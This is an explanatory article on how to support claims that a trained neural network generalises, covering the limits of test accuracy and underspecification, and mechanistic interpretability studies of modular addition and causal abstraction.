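# How to support claims that a trained neural network generalises beyond its training distribution

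## What the claim says and why test accuracy does not settle it

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. A training algorithm sets these numbers by repeatedly running the network on examples with known answers (the training data), measuring the error, and adjusting the numbers a little to reduce it. Nobody writes down the rule that the finished network follows. To find out how well it works, developers usually hold back some of the examples, run the network on them after training, and report the share of correct answers, called the test accuracy.

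Generalisation means success on inputs outside the training data. High test accuracy is some evidence of it, but a network can reach the same score by learning a procedure that works on every input, by learning a partial rule that happens to work on the test inputs, or by memorising answers that overlap with the test. The difference matters a great deal when people use the network on inputs unlike those in the test.

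### The parts of a generalisation claim

A generalisation claim has four parts: a particular network, a target function (which assigns the correct answer to each input), a stated set or distribution of inputs, and a success rate. With f for the network, g for the target function, D for the distribution and ε for the tolerated failure rate, the claim is that

Pr[f(x) = g(x)] ≥ 1 − ε, for x drawn from D.

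"This model can add" is too vague to be such a claim. It could mean that the model adds two-digit numbers correctly 99% of the time, or that it adds all integers correctly. A claim can also be vague about which network it covers. "The network" means one fixed set of trained weights, not the design or the training recipe, because running the same recipe again produces a different network.

Most confusion comes from the stated inputs. Three claims about the same network can sound alike:

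- It succeeds on unseen in-distribution (ID) inputs, meaning new draws from the distribution that supplied the training data.
- It succeeds on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, drawn from a distribution that differs from the training distribution in some stated way, such as longer strings or sentences with a different structure.
- It succeeds on every input in a domain. No distribution comes into this claim, and a single counterexample refutes it.

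An ordinary held-out test gives direct evidence only about unseen in-distribution (ID) inputs. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes what the test provides as a contract about aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution. The contract does not cover shifted inputs, and it permits exceptions.

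### One training set, several rules

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) built a small task in which the gap between these claims is as wide as possible. A network reads a string of up to 40 brackets and outputs True or False. One possible rule, equal-count, gives True when the string has as many "(" as ")". Another, nested, also requires that, reading from the left, the number of ")" never exceeds the number of "(". Half of the million training strings satisfy both rules and half satisfy neither, so the two rules agree on every training string. A third, much cruder rule gives True whenever the first symbol is "(".

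| String | Equal-count | Nested | First symbol | Can occur in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (())() | True | True | True | yes |
| (()))) | False | False | True | yes |
| )))( | False | False | False | yes |
|)( | True | False | True | no |
| ))(( | True | False | False | no |

If the target function is the nesting rule, a network that checks nesting has a general solution, a procedure that gives the right answer on every string in the domain. The equal-count rule is then a heuristic, because it is right on some inputs and wrong on others, and a shortcut, because it passes the usual test. But the training data would fit equally well if the designer had meant the equal-count rule, in which case that rule would be the general solution and the nesting rule would be the mistake.

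A network that only memorised would store a table of training strings and their labels, with no rule for other strings. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) recounts that networks have the capacity for this: Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that networks with millions of parameters can fit random labels perfectly, where there is no rule to find. A held-out test exposes pure memorisation well if the held-out inputs are really new, but even in this example some may not be. There are only 16,796 properly nested strings of length 20, and the training set has half a million nested strings with lengths clustered around 20. If the draws were roughly even, nearly all the nested strings of that length appeared in training, and a memorised table would do well on them.

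A held-out test also detects a network that uses only the first-symbol rule. Such a network would score about 75%, because the rule labels all the True strings correctly but only half of the False ones.

The equal-count rule, by contrast, agrees with the nested rule on every string that the training distribution can produce, so a network following either rule gives identical outputs on any ID sample. Their scores would stay exactly equal however many ID test strings were added. The two rules disagree on "())(", which has two brackets of each kind but more closing than opening brackets after three symbols. (Separating equal-count from the first-symbol rule takes a different string, such as "))((".) Li and colleagues trained 270 networks on this task, all with at least 99% ID accuracy, and some followed one rule and some the other.

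### What a clean test result bounds

The bracket task is deliberately extreme. In practice, the test distribution usually gives the troublesome inputs some small probability, which makes statistical methods more useful.

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 inputs independently from the test distribution and the network gets all of them right. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^1000. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. For n inputs with no failures, the limit is 1 − α^(1/n), where α = 0.05 for 95% confidence, and a common approximation is 3/n. For n = 1,000, the exact limit is 0.299%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the same limit for drug trials in which no patient has a bad reaction.

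This guarantee requires no knowledge of how the network works, but it covers only average accuracy over the test distribution. Suppose the network fails on every input in a region that holds 0.1% of that distribution and is correct everywhere else. The chance that 1,000 draws all miss the region, giving a perfect score, is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. It takes about 3,000 draws to reduce that chance to 5%. Accuracy is 99.9% as long as inputs keep coming from the test distribution, but it drops to 50% if usage shifts so that half of the inputs fall in the region.

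The larger the shift, the less an ID bound limits the failure rate on shifted inputs. If no region becomes more than W times as common, the failure rate after the shift is at most W times the failure rate before it. In the example W is 500, and 500 times 0.3% is 150%, so the bound is uninformative. To guarantee a failure rate below 1% after such a shift, the tester would need an ID bound of 0.002%, which takes roughly 150,000 tests without a failure, and would have to know W in advance. For the bracket strings W is infinite, because "())(" has probability zero in training.

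A test with no failures is also weaker evidence when the failures in question are rarer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much such a result should sway someone who is undecided between two failure rates. Kaur's subject is red-teaming, the attempt to provoke harmful outputs, but the arithmetic applies to any independent pass-or-fail trials. When the candidate rates are 1% and 0.5%, 458 trials without a failure shift the odds tenfold towards the lower rate. When they are 0.1% and 0.05%, 520 trials without a failure are 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower, so they barely favour the lower rate. Kaur lists two requirements besides sample size. The test inputs must represent the inputs in deployment, and passing must reflect a property that extends beyond the particular test items.

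A trained network's errors can cluster on particular inputs, and a shift that makes those inputs more common then does more harm than it would if the errors were thinly scattered. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, found such clusters in three small language models. They took grade-school arithmetic problems, replaced the names and quantities with slots, and generated about 100,000 versions of each problem. In one problem about coloured golf balls, 82% of the errors of gpt-oss-20b (run at low reasoning effort) occurred when the fraction was 2/7. In another, 86% of the errors of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct occurred when the ratio of sugar to water ended in 1, which led the model to make an unwarranted conversion from cups to teaspoons. A single value accounted for 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's errors on a third problem. They counted an error only when the majority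 of repeated answers was wrong, so these are not random slips.

Kim and colleagues use the clustering by sampling more and more heavily from the values that have produced errors, then correcting the estimate for the uneven sampling. In the best case, their procedure needed 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling for the same precision. However, it can only start once a draw has hit a failure, and it has no information about regions that no draw has reached.

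### A hundred copies of BERT

The best-known demonstration with a language model is in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned Google's BERT model 100 times on the same task, which means they continued its training on data for that task. The runs differed only in the initial weights of the small classifier on top of BERT and in the order of the training examples.

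The task was natural language inference, in which the network must output whether the first of two sentences entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The training data and the ID test came from the MNLI collection. For the OOD test, McCoy and colleagues used HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose certain heuristics. One of these is lexical overlap, which means assuming that a sentence entails any other sentence made up of its words. This heuristic gives the right answer on many pairs but fails on "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where neither entails the other.

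| Test | Lowest of 100 runs | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (ID) | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| HANS, lexical overlap gives the right answer | 93% | 98% | 96% |
| HANS, lexical overlap gives the wrong answer | 5% | 55% | 28% |
| of these, subject and object swapped | 0% | 66.2% | 19% |

On the ID test, any two runs agreed on 93.1% of the examples on average, and their accuracies differed by only about one percentage point. A developer choosing among them by test accuracy would have seen no sign that some runs got every swapped sentence wrong while others got most of them right.

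These results do not show that even the best runs had learned English syntax. The top run scored 55% on the overlap category of HANS, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. No run exceeded 24% on either of two other groups of pairs, where different heuristics fail. The runs differed in how strongly they depended on lexical overlap. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training has many end points that fit the data equally well, and that trivial random choices decide which one a run reaches. Later work on the same 100 networks is consistent with this explanation. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports Juneja and colleagues' finding that sorting the networks by overlap score is essentially equivalent to sorting them by which separate low-error basin their weights lie in.

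McCoy and colleagues guessed that the spread would grow if BERT's original training varied too. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, ran a similar experiment on a toy scale. They trained 278 small networks from scratch on statements about distances and other geometric relations among 5,175 cities, changing only the random seeds, and then fine-tuned each network to work out angles between cities. The OOD test mixed cities in the Americas with cities elsewhere, which the fine-tuning examples never did. OOD accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, although the networks' losses before fine-tuning were all within 5% of each other. ID accuracy partly predicted OOD accuracy (the correlation was 0.51), but the median network reached 89% on ID inputs, and many networks that failed OOD fitted the ID task just as well as those that succeeded.

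D'Amour and colleagues call the general phenomenon underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified when it could return many networks with equally good held-out scores. They found the same sensitivity to random seeds in image recognition, medical imaging and prediction from health records. They distinguish underspecification from a more familiar problem, in which the shortcut improves ID accuracy. For example, a skin lesion classifier may rely on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions, because the marks help predict the diagnosis. In an underspecified problem, nothing in the training data favours the shortcut, so another training run may well avoid it.

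They recommend stress tests, which evaluate a model on inputs chosen to probe a stated requirement, such as performance on a subgroup, performance after a particular shift, or stability under a small edit to the input. Stress tests are indispensable, but each one can distinguish only between rules that give different outputs on its inputs. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) also warns that a high OOD score can be accidental.

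### What looking inside might add

The adjustable numbers in a network are called weights, or parameters, and the network applies them in layers. In the simplest design, as Freeborn sets it out, each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, adds constants, and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The numbers a layer produces are called activations, and they change with each input to the network, even though the weights stay fixed after training.

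Transformers, the design behind BERT and most current language models, first convert each token (a word, part of a word, a digit or a bracket) into a list of numbers called its embedding. Attention heads then move information between positions in the sequence. For each position, a head computes a weight for each of the other positions available to it, then takes the weighted sum of their information. In Li and colleagues' bracket networks, the network gives its answer at an end-of-string marker, so a researcher can see how much weight each head gives each bracket there. A circuit is a group of components, such as attention heads, that together carry out an identifiable part of the computation. Ablation means removing or neutralising a component, for example by setting its output to zero, to see how the network's output changes.

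The study of these internals is called mechanistic interpretability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets an ambitious standard, counting a network's decision-making as understood when people can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals.

Test results alone are not enough to establish how a network labels untested inputs. There are about 2.2 trillion bracket strings of up to 40 symbols. If a network is tested on any million of them, then for every function that fits the results and labels a given untested string True, another fits them and labels that string False, because changing that one label doesn't affect the results. A claim about untested inputs therefore needs support from something besides the results. For unseen ID inputs, that support comes from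 random sampling and the assumption that future inputs come from the same distribution as the tests. For shifted inputs, it might be a known limit on the size of the shift or a reason to think that the same rule still applies. A claim about every input needs an exhaustive check, a proof, or a premise about the mechanism.

The network's weights determine its output on every string, including "())(", but it is hard to work out what they imply without running trillions of inputs. If a researcher could show that a bracket network keeps a running tally of open brackets and outputs False whenever the tally drops below zero, the explanation would cover strings that nobody has tried.

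There is some evidence that a network's internals carry information about generalisation that its outputs lack. Of Yang and Park's 278 networks, 15 generalised reasonably well. When Yang and Park ranked the networks before fine-tuning, the tenth with the lowest loss contained 2 of those 15, while the top tenth by a simple linear readout of activations contained 7, which is better but far from reliable. They also took two networks that generalised badly and trained them to reproduce the activations of a good one. This raised their out-of-distribution accuracy to 28% and 27%, whereas training them to reproduce the good network's outputs left it at 7%.

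Inspecting a network's internals also requires an assumption, because researchers usually work out a mechanism by watching the network process particular inputs, and it may use a different mechanism on others. This happened in some of Li and colleagues' single-layer networks, which classified ID strings almost perfectly and used the first-symbol rule only for OOD strings. An interpretation can also be ambiguous in the same way as a rule. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a translation network and a set of texts in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron (a single unit in a layer) that responds to these words could be tracking the profession or the gender, and an observer cannot determine which from those texts.

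## Comparing a learned mechanism with a known solution to modular addition

A learned mechanism is easiest to recognise when the task has a known solution, because researchers can compare the network's internals with it. Modular addition is the most thoroughly studied case. The task is to take two whole numbers a and b, each from 0 to p − 1, and return the remainder after dividing a + b by p, written (a + b) mod p. Hours on a clock add this way with p = 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

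The network receives a and b as arbitrary tokens, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4. It gives each of the p possible answers a score, called a logit, and its answer is the one with the highest logit.

### Grokking

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on this task with p = 113. They used 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs for training and tested the network on the rest. It soon got every training pair right, but test accuracy stayed low for thousands of epochs (passes through the training data). After about 10,000 epochs it climbed to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues had reported this kind of delayed jump in 2022 and named it grokking.

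Grokking makes a good test case because one network passes from memorisation to a general solution while its training accuracy stays at 100%. However, Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without weight decay (which keeps shrinking the weights during training) or some other restraint on the network. They also found that with enough training data, training and test error fell together, without the delay that defines grokking.

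### The Fourier algorithm

The learned algorithm places the numbers around a circle. For a chosen frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and p is the modulus. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles, which wrap around the circle as modular addition requires.

The network's embedding supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). The attention and neuron layers combine these values according to two standard identities:

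cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For each candidate answer c, the output weights then compute

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

This score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. The full network computes such a score at several frequencies and adds the results.

Take p = 7, a = 5, b = 4 and k = 1. The embedding of 5 is (cos, sin) = (−0.22, −0.97) and that of 4 is (−0.90, −0.43). The identities give (−0.22, 0.97) for the sum, which is the position of 2 on the circle, and 9 mod 7 is indeed 2. The scores are:

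| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos(2π(9 − c)/7) | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

With seven answers, the correct one scores well above the others. With 113 answers and k = 1, its neighbours score cos(2π/113), or about 0.9985, which is only 0.0015 below the correct answer's score of 1. Changing k does not widen this gap, because 113 is prime and a different pair of wrong answers then comes just as close. Any gap would be enough in exact arithmetic, but a small error elsewhere in the network could overturn one this small, and the network would need very large weights to turn it into a confident output.

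Several frequencies together work much better than one because each gives nearly the top score to different wrong answers. Nanda and colleagues' network mainly used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and its immediate neighbours score about −2. The highest-scoring wrong answers are those 16 places away on either side, which score about 2.6.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, prove a general version of this. Suppose m frequencies, chosen at random, each contribute a cosine to the score for n possible answers. With probability at least ρ, the correct answer leads every wrong one by more than δm, provided that

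m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

Six frequencies are enough to give the correct answer a lead of a tenth of the maximum score with 90% probability when n = 113, and 13 are enough when there are a million possible answers.

The score depends only on a + b − c, so the same comparison applies to every pair. Checking the 112 possible wrong differences once therefore proves that the five-frequency formula is correct on all 12,769 pairs. Experiments are still needed to test whether the trained network follows the formula closely enough.

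### Four kinds of evidence for the match

Nanda and colleagues first looked for periodic structure by applying a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, to the embedding. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had appreciable strength. Attention weights and neuron activations also rose and fell regularly as a and b changed. We would not expect this regularity in a network that had only memorised unrelated cases, so it is strong evidence against pure memorisation. However, it does not establish what the waves are for. One of the six frequencies is clearly present in the embedding, but the later layers make no significant use of it.

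The formula also predicts the size of every logit, which is a much stricter requirement than getting the answers right. There are 113 logits for each input pair, or about 1.44 million in all. With one adjustable weight for each of the five frequencies, the formula explained 95% of their variance. It also fitted the intermediate values, with cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) explaining 93% to 98% of the variance in the combinations of neurons that the output weights use.

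This fit rules out procedures that give the same answers with a different pattern of logits. For example, a perfect lookup table might give the correct answer a high logit and all the others equal, lower logits. That pattern contains all 56 frequencies in equal strength, so any five would explain only about 9% of its variance. But a 95% fit leaves 5% of the variance unexplained, and that 5% could still be important to how the network computes its answers.

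Ablation tests whether a second mechanism is supplying the right answers. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss (the error measure that training reduces) considerably, whereas removing everything else lowered it by 70%. One step earlier in the network, ten directions in the neuron activations carry the sine and cosine for each frequency. Keeping only these directions halved the loss, and removing only these raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. The network therefore needs these components, and its loss is lower without the rest, which rules out a second mechanism supplying the right answers. Interchange interventions check the individual steps more strictly, by replacing an internal value computed on one input with the value computed on another.

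For the last kind of evidence, Nanda and colleagues defined two losses and computed them on copies of the network saved during training. Restricted loss is computed with only the five key frequencies kept in the logits, so it falls when the Fourier algorithm begins to work. Excluded loss is computed on the training pairs with those frequencies removed from the logits. It stays low while the network relies on memorised answers and rises when the network comes to depend on the algorithm.

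- Up to about epoch 1,400, excluded loss fell along with training loss and restricted loss stayed high. The network was memorising.
- From 1,400 to 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, although ordinary training and test loss barely moved. The general mechanism was forming.
- From 9,400 to 14,000, test loss dropped suddenly and the total size of the weights fell sharply, as weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution.

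These measurements show that the general solution did not first appear when test accuracy jumped. They also distinguish memorised from computed answers on the training pairs, where accuracy is 100% either way. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Someone watching the training run at epoch 5,000 would not have known which five frequencies to track, and Nanda and colleagues had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

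Similar structure appears in other settings. *Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026) reports a pronounced loop in the representations of a transformer with p = 197 after grokking, detected by a method that looks for loops in data without reference to frequencies. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating network that learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

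### Clocks and pizzas

A network can have circular embeddings and perfect accuracy without using Nanda and colleagues' algorithm. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares two small transformers with p = 59. One had ordinary attention. The other had all its attention weights fixed at a constant, which removed the easiest way to multiply its inputs, a step the identities require. Both learned the task, but the ordinary network used Nanda and colleagues' algorithm, which the paper calls the Clock, while the other used a different algorithm, called the Pizza.

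In the Pizza algorithm the network averages the positions of a and b on the circle, which gives a point somewhere inside it. The direction of this midpoint from the centre indicates the sum, up to a half-turn that the later steps cancel out. Its distance from the centre depends on how far apart a and b were. The resulting score for c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is the Clock score multiplied by an extra factor. In the p = 7 example, 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 both give 2. The Clock score for c = 2 is 1 in both cases. The Pizza score is 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 6 + 3, because 6 and 3 lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle and their midpoint is close to the centre. The neighbouring answers then score 0.14, so the lead shrinks from 0.34 to 0.08.

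Zhong and colleagues tested for this difference by measuring how strongly the correct answer's logit depended on a − b, on a scale where values near 0 mean strong dependence. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85. When they cut the embeddings down to a single circle, the constant-attention network was right on only 32.8% of pairs, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts. With three circles it reached 91.4%, because each circle covers some of the pairs on which the others are weak.

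The single-circle experiment also shows that a moderately good fit can be misleading. The Clock formula explained about 75% of the variance in the constant-attention network's logits, while the Pizza formula explained 99%. If nobody had thought of an alternative to the Clock, the 75% might have been taken as partial confirmation of it.

Many networks used neither algorithm in its pure form. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention and the width of the network, they found signs of hybrids, in which some circles worked as Clocks and others as Pizzas. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of their networks with two to four layers, had embeddings that met their criterion for circles. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not analyse in detail. Finding a mechanism in one trained network is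 therefore weak evidence that another network uses it, even when both solve the whole task.

### One template for both algorithms

McCracken and colleagues argue that Clocks and Pizzas are two versions of the same abstract procedure. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to identify a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 after division by 7 and remainder 10 after division by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and only 10 is in both sets.

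This exact method does not work for a prime such as 113, which has no smaller factors except 1. According to McCracken and colleagues, networks use an approximate version. A neuron with a given frequency responds when the answer lies in a group of numbers that are close together on that frequency's circle. Each circle orders the numbers differently, so the groups overlap in different ways, and the correct answer is the one best supported by the groups combined.

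They tested this account on transformers of both types and on multilayer perceptrons (networks of neuron layers without attention), with one to four layers. In the first layer, simple sine waves fitted the neurons closely. Across a wide range of settings, replacing neurons throughout the networks with fitted waves did not reduce accuracy, although the later layers of transformers required a more complicated formula. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of p, as their theorem suggests. They could not explain why adding a layer or a trainable embedding makes a network switch from using nearly all the available frequencies to using a handful.

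The unification convincingly describes what these networks have in common, but the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured remain. Unlike a Clock, a Pizza has small leads on nearly opposite pairs. Predicting which inputs will fail first in a damaged network therefore requires the more detailed description. The template also doesn't specify the strengths or phases (horizontal shifts) of the waves, and a network can get these wrong.

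### How neurons combine, and why training finds waves

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how unreliable individual neurons produce a reliable answer. In its two-layer networks, trained with p = 23 and 512 neurons, each neuron learned a single frequency. Each neuron's output wave had twice the phase of its input wave, and the neurons that shared a frequency had phases spread evenly around the circle.

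In the simplest case, where neurons square their input, each neuron contributes a useful term, cos(w(a + b − c)), and several unwanted ones that depend on its phase. Most of the unwanted terms vanish when averaged over evenly spread phases. Two remain, with peaks at 2a and 2b (mod p) that are each half as high as the peak at a + b. He et al. describe the process as majority voting and call the result a flawed indicator function, because a perfect one would be nonzero only at the correct answer.

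They also prove that frequencies compete within each neuron during training until one grows to dominate. A frequency has the advantage if it starts strong and its input and output phases are already well matched. For most of this analysis, they trained on the complete table of sums, with no held-out pairs. The analysis therefore explains the mechanism's origin more directly than it explains generalisation, although they extend it to grokking separately.

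Their proof starts by breaking the weights down into waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examines why waves matter in training. Increasing a by 1 shifts the correct answer by 1, whatever b is. When the weights are small, this regularity controls the main terms of the training updates. Waves are the patterns that keep their shape under such shifts, so each frequency grows nearly independently of the others.

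In their analysis, weight decay sets a threshold, and a neuron whose waves grow too slowly shrinks towards zero. In experiments where networks trained on 80% of the addition table with some labels wrong, those without weight decay fitted the training data perfectly but scored 0% on the test data. A small amount of weight decay raised test accuracy to almost 100%, and too much prevented learning. The analysis and experiments give some reason to expect other training runs to find Fourier solutions under similar conditions, but they don't show whether any particular network has found one.

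The same algorithm can also occupy different numbers of neurons. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rule, which is how training computes and applies each neuron's error signal. With p = 31, every rule that produced grokking led to the Fourier algorithm, and their checks ruled out the Pizza algorithm. The Fourier algorithm occupied the equivalent of 154 of the first layer's 256 neurons after ordinary training, and 254 when every neuron received an error signal of equal size.

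Test accuracy averaged 99.8% in the concentrated networks and 97.6% in the spread-out ones. Sager and colleagues fitted the trigonometric formula to the logits of each kind of network. Used alone, the formula classified every held-out pair correctly in both cases. Because the formula was more accurate than the networks it described, its accuracy cannot be used as a measure of theirs.

### A correct algorithm in a network that fails

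*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, March 2026) describes networks whose weights contained most of what modular addition requires, although the networks could not do it. They were multilayer perceptrons with one hidden layer of 256 neurons, trained on 30% of the addition table modulo 97. In some runs, Swaroop replaced a share of the training labels with wrong answers.

Each neuron has one weight for every possible a, one for every possible b and one for every answer. Laid out in order, each set of weights forms a more or less clean wave. Swaroop recorded each neuron's main frequency and the phases of its three waves, then built an idealised network from these numbers alone. It used cosine waves for the output weights and square waves for the input weights, because the trained input weights mostly took one of two values.

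| Network | Its own accuracy on held-out pairs | Accuracy of the idealised version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, end of training | 99.98% | 99.92% |
| Correct labels, just after memorising | 0.00% | 85.2% |
| 30% wrong labels, end of training | 0.40% | 95.8% |
| Correct labels, tanh neurons, end of training | 99.6% | 0.8% |

The network trained with 30% wrong labels scored below the roughly 1% expected from guessing, but its idealised version scored 95.8%. Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm already present in the weights during memorisation.

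The procedure builds in a good deal of knowledge about the solution. In a separate test, Swaroop built networks from scratch with random input phases and made each output phase the sum of the two input phases. With 256 neurons, they scored 98.5%. So the trained weights only had to supply matching frequencies and this one relation between phases, and the idealised design supplied everything else. The relation is still a real property of the trained weights, since the same procedure applied to random weights scored about 1%. But detecting a trace of an algorithm in the weights doesn't show that the network can carry it out. In the failing networks, the part of the weights that the procedure discarded was evidently enough to stop the algorithm from working.

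The last row of the table shows the opposite mismatch. With tanh neurons (which use a smooth S-shaped function instead of the usual one), the network solved the task but the idealised version failed, because the phases followed a slightly different relation. An idealised model's accuracy can therefore overstate or understate the network's. Nanda and colleagues' case is stronger because their network was itself nearly always right, and most of their ablations changed that network one part at a time.

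### What the match adds to the test result

Nanda and colleagues' network has only 12,769 possible inputs, so a computer can check its output on all of them almost instantly. This exhaustive check, rather than the Fourier analysis, establishes how often the network is right. Their test set already included every pair outside the training set, but those pairs are in-distribution because they come from the same addition table as the training pairs.

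The mechanism explains how training on 30% of the table could be enough. For example, the network learns a position on each circle for the number 5, and that position works for every number added to 5, including those never paired with it in training. The explanation is well supported for this network, but it does not show that the network can add numbers outside the table. The network has embeddings only for the numbers 0 to 112, and its weights fix the modulus. The formula works for any modulus, but adding modulo 127 would require training and checking another network.

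If the table were too large to check every pair, the claim would depend more on the explanation, and a 95% fit would not be enough. An average fit allows a few large errors, and a single large error can make the answer wrong. A claim about every pair would need a guarantee that each logit differs from the formula's value by less than half the correct answer's lead over the runner-up. Proofs about networks trained on group operations aim for this kind of bound.

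### Holding out whole tasks

An experiment can also test broader generalisation by changing what it holds out. *Learning to grok* (He, Doshi and colleagues, 2024; the first author is a different He) uses a family of tasks of the form z = ax + by mod 29. Each of the 841 choices of the coefficients a and b defines a task. The network receives up to 32 worked examples of x, y and z, but never the coefficients, and has to give z for new values of x and y.

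He et al. trained on some of the tasks and held out the rest. They tested in-distribution generalisation with new values of x and y in the training tasks, and out-of-distribution generalisation with tasks that had new coefficients. A network that has memorised the training tasks can use the examples to pick the matching one, which is enough to pass the in-distribution test but fails when the coefficients are new.

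Networks with six transformer blocks began to solve new tasks once training included about 256 tasks, and their accuracy on the training tasks fell at the same time. With exactly 256 tasks, this ability appeared during training and then faded as training continued.

The networks appeared to use two methods. The first, which He and colleagues call Ratio Matching, scales an example, so it works only if the query is a multiple of one. Suppose the hidden coefficients are both 6, and the examples include (x, y) = (2, 3) with z = 1. The query (4, 6) is twice that example, so its answer is 2 × 1 = 2. The second method, Modular Regression, combines examples. If (1, 1) with z = 12 is also available, the query (3, 4) is the sum of the two examples, so its answer is 1 + 12 = 13.

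Modular Regression can answer many more queries than Ratio Matching. From one nonzero example, Ratio Matching can answer only the 29 multiples of that example (counting zero), out of 841 possible queries. From ten examples, it can answer at most 281. Modular Regression can answer all 841 from any two examples that are not multiples of each other. In the terms used for the bracket task, Ratio Matching is a heuristic and Modular Regression is a general solution. With about ten examples, networks with four blocks were nearly perfect on new tasks, and their answers matched Modular Regression. Networks with two blocks used Ratio Matching and did worse.

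There are only 841 tasks, but a sequence of 32 pairs can take more than 10^93 forms, so testing cannot show that a network is right on all of them. Knowing the mechanism could support a claim that broad, because a network that carried out Modular Regression would be right on every sequence whose examples determine the answer. He and colleagues' evidence is not yet strong enough to establish that a network does this. They rely largely on matching patterns of correct and incorrect answers, together with regular structure in the attention weights and activations, and they acknowledge that they do not understand what every component does in the deeper networks.

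## Testing whether the network runs the proposed algorithm

A more direct test than comparing answers is to change a value inside the network and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) develops this idea into a general method and explains it with a network that adds three numbers from 0 to 9.

### Swapping a value between two runs

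One way to add a, b and c is to compute S = a + b and then S + c. Geiger and colleagues write this algorithm as a graph, with a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those computed directly from it. They then choose a place in the network, such as a neuron or a group of neurons, that might hold S. An alignment assigns every variable in the algorithm to a place in the network.

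The third step is the interchange intervention. The researchers run the network on the source input, (4, 5, 6), and record the activations at the chosen place. Then they run it on the base input, (1, 2, 3), but replace the activations at that place with the recorded ones. The same swap in the algorithm changes S from 3 to 9, so the output becomes 9 + 3 = 12. If the place holds S, the network should also output 12 instead of 6.

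An output of 12 rules out several alternatives. The output would still be 6 if the network made no use of the place, 9 if the place held only a, and 15 if it held the whole sum. But the output would also be 12 if the place held b + c or a + c, because every number in this source is 3 larger than its counterpart in the base. The source (2, 4, 7) separates all the possibilities:

| What the place holds | Nothing used | a | b | a + b | c | a + c | b + c | a + b + c |
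|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output with source (4, 5, 6) | 6 | 9 | 9 | 12 | 9 | 12 | 12 | 15 |
| Output with source (2, 4, 7) | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |

If the network and the algorithm agree for every base and source, and the same is true of a second place that holds c, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. That is, it is a simpler description whose variables respond to interventions as the matching parts of the network do. This conclusion is relative to the chosen alignment, according to a Stanford AI Lab article on the method.

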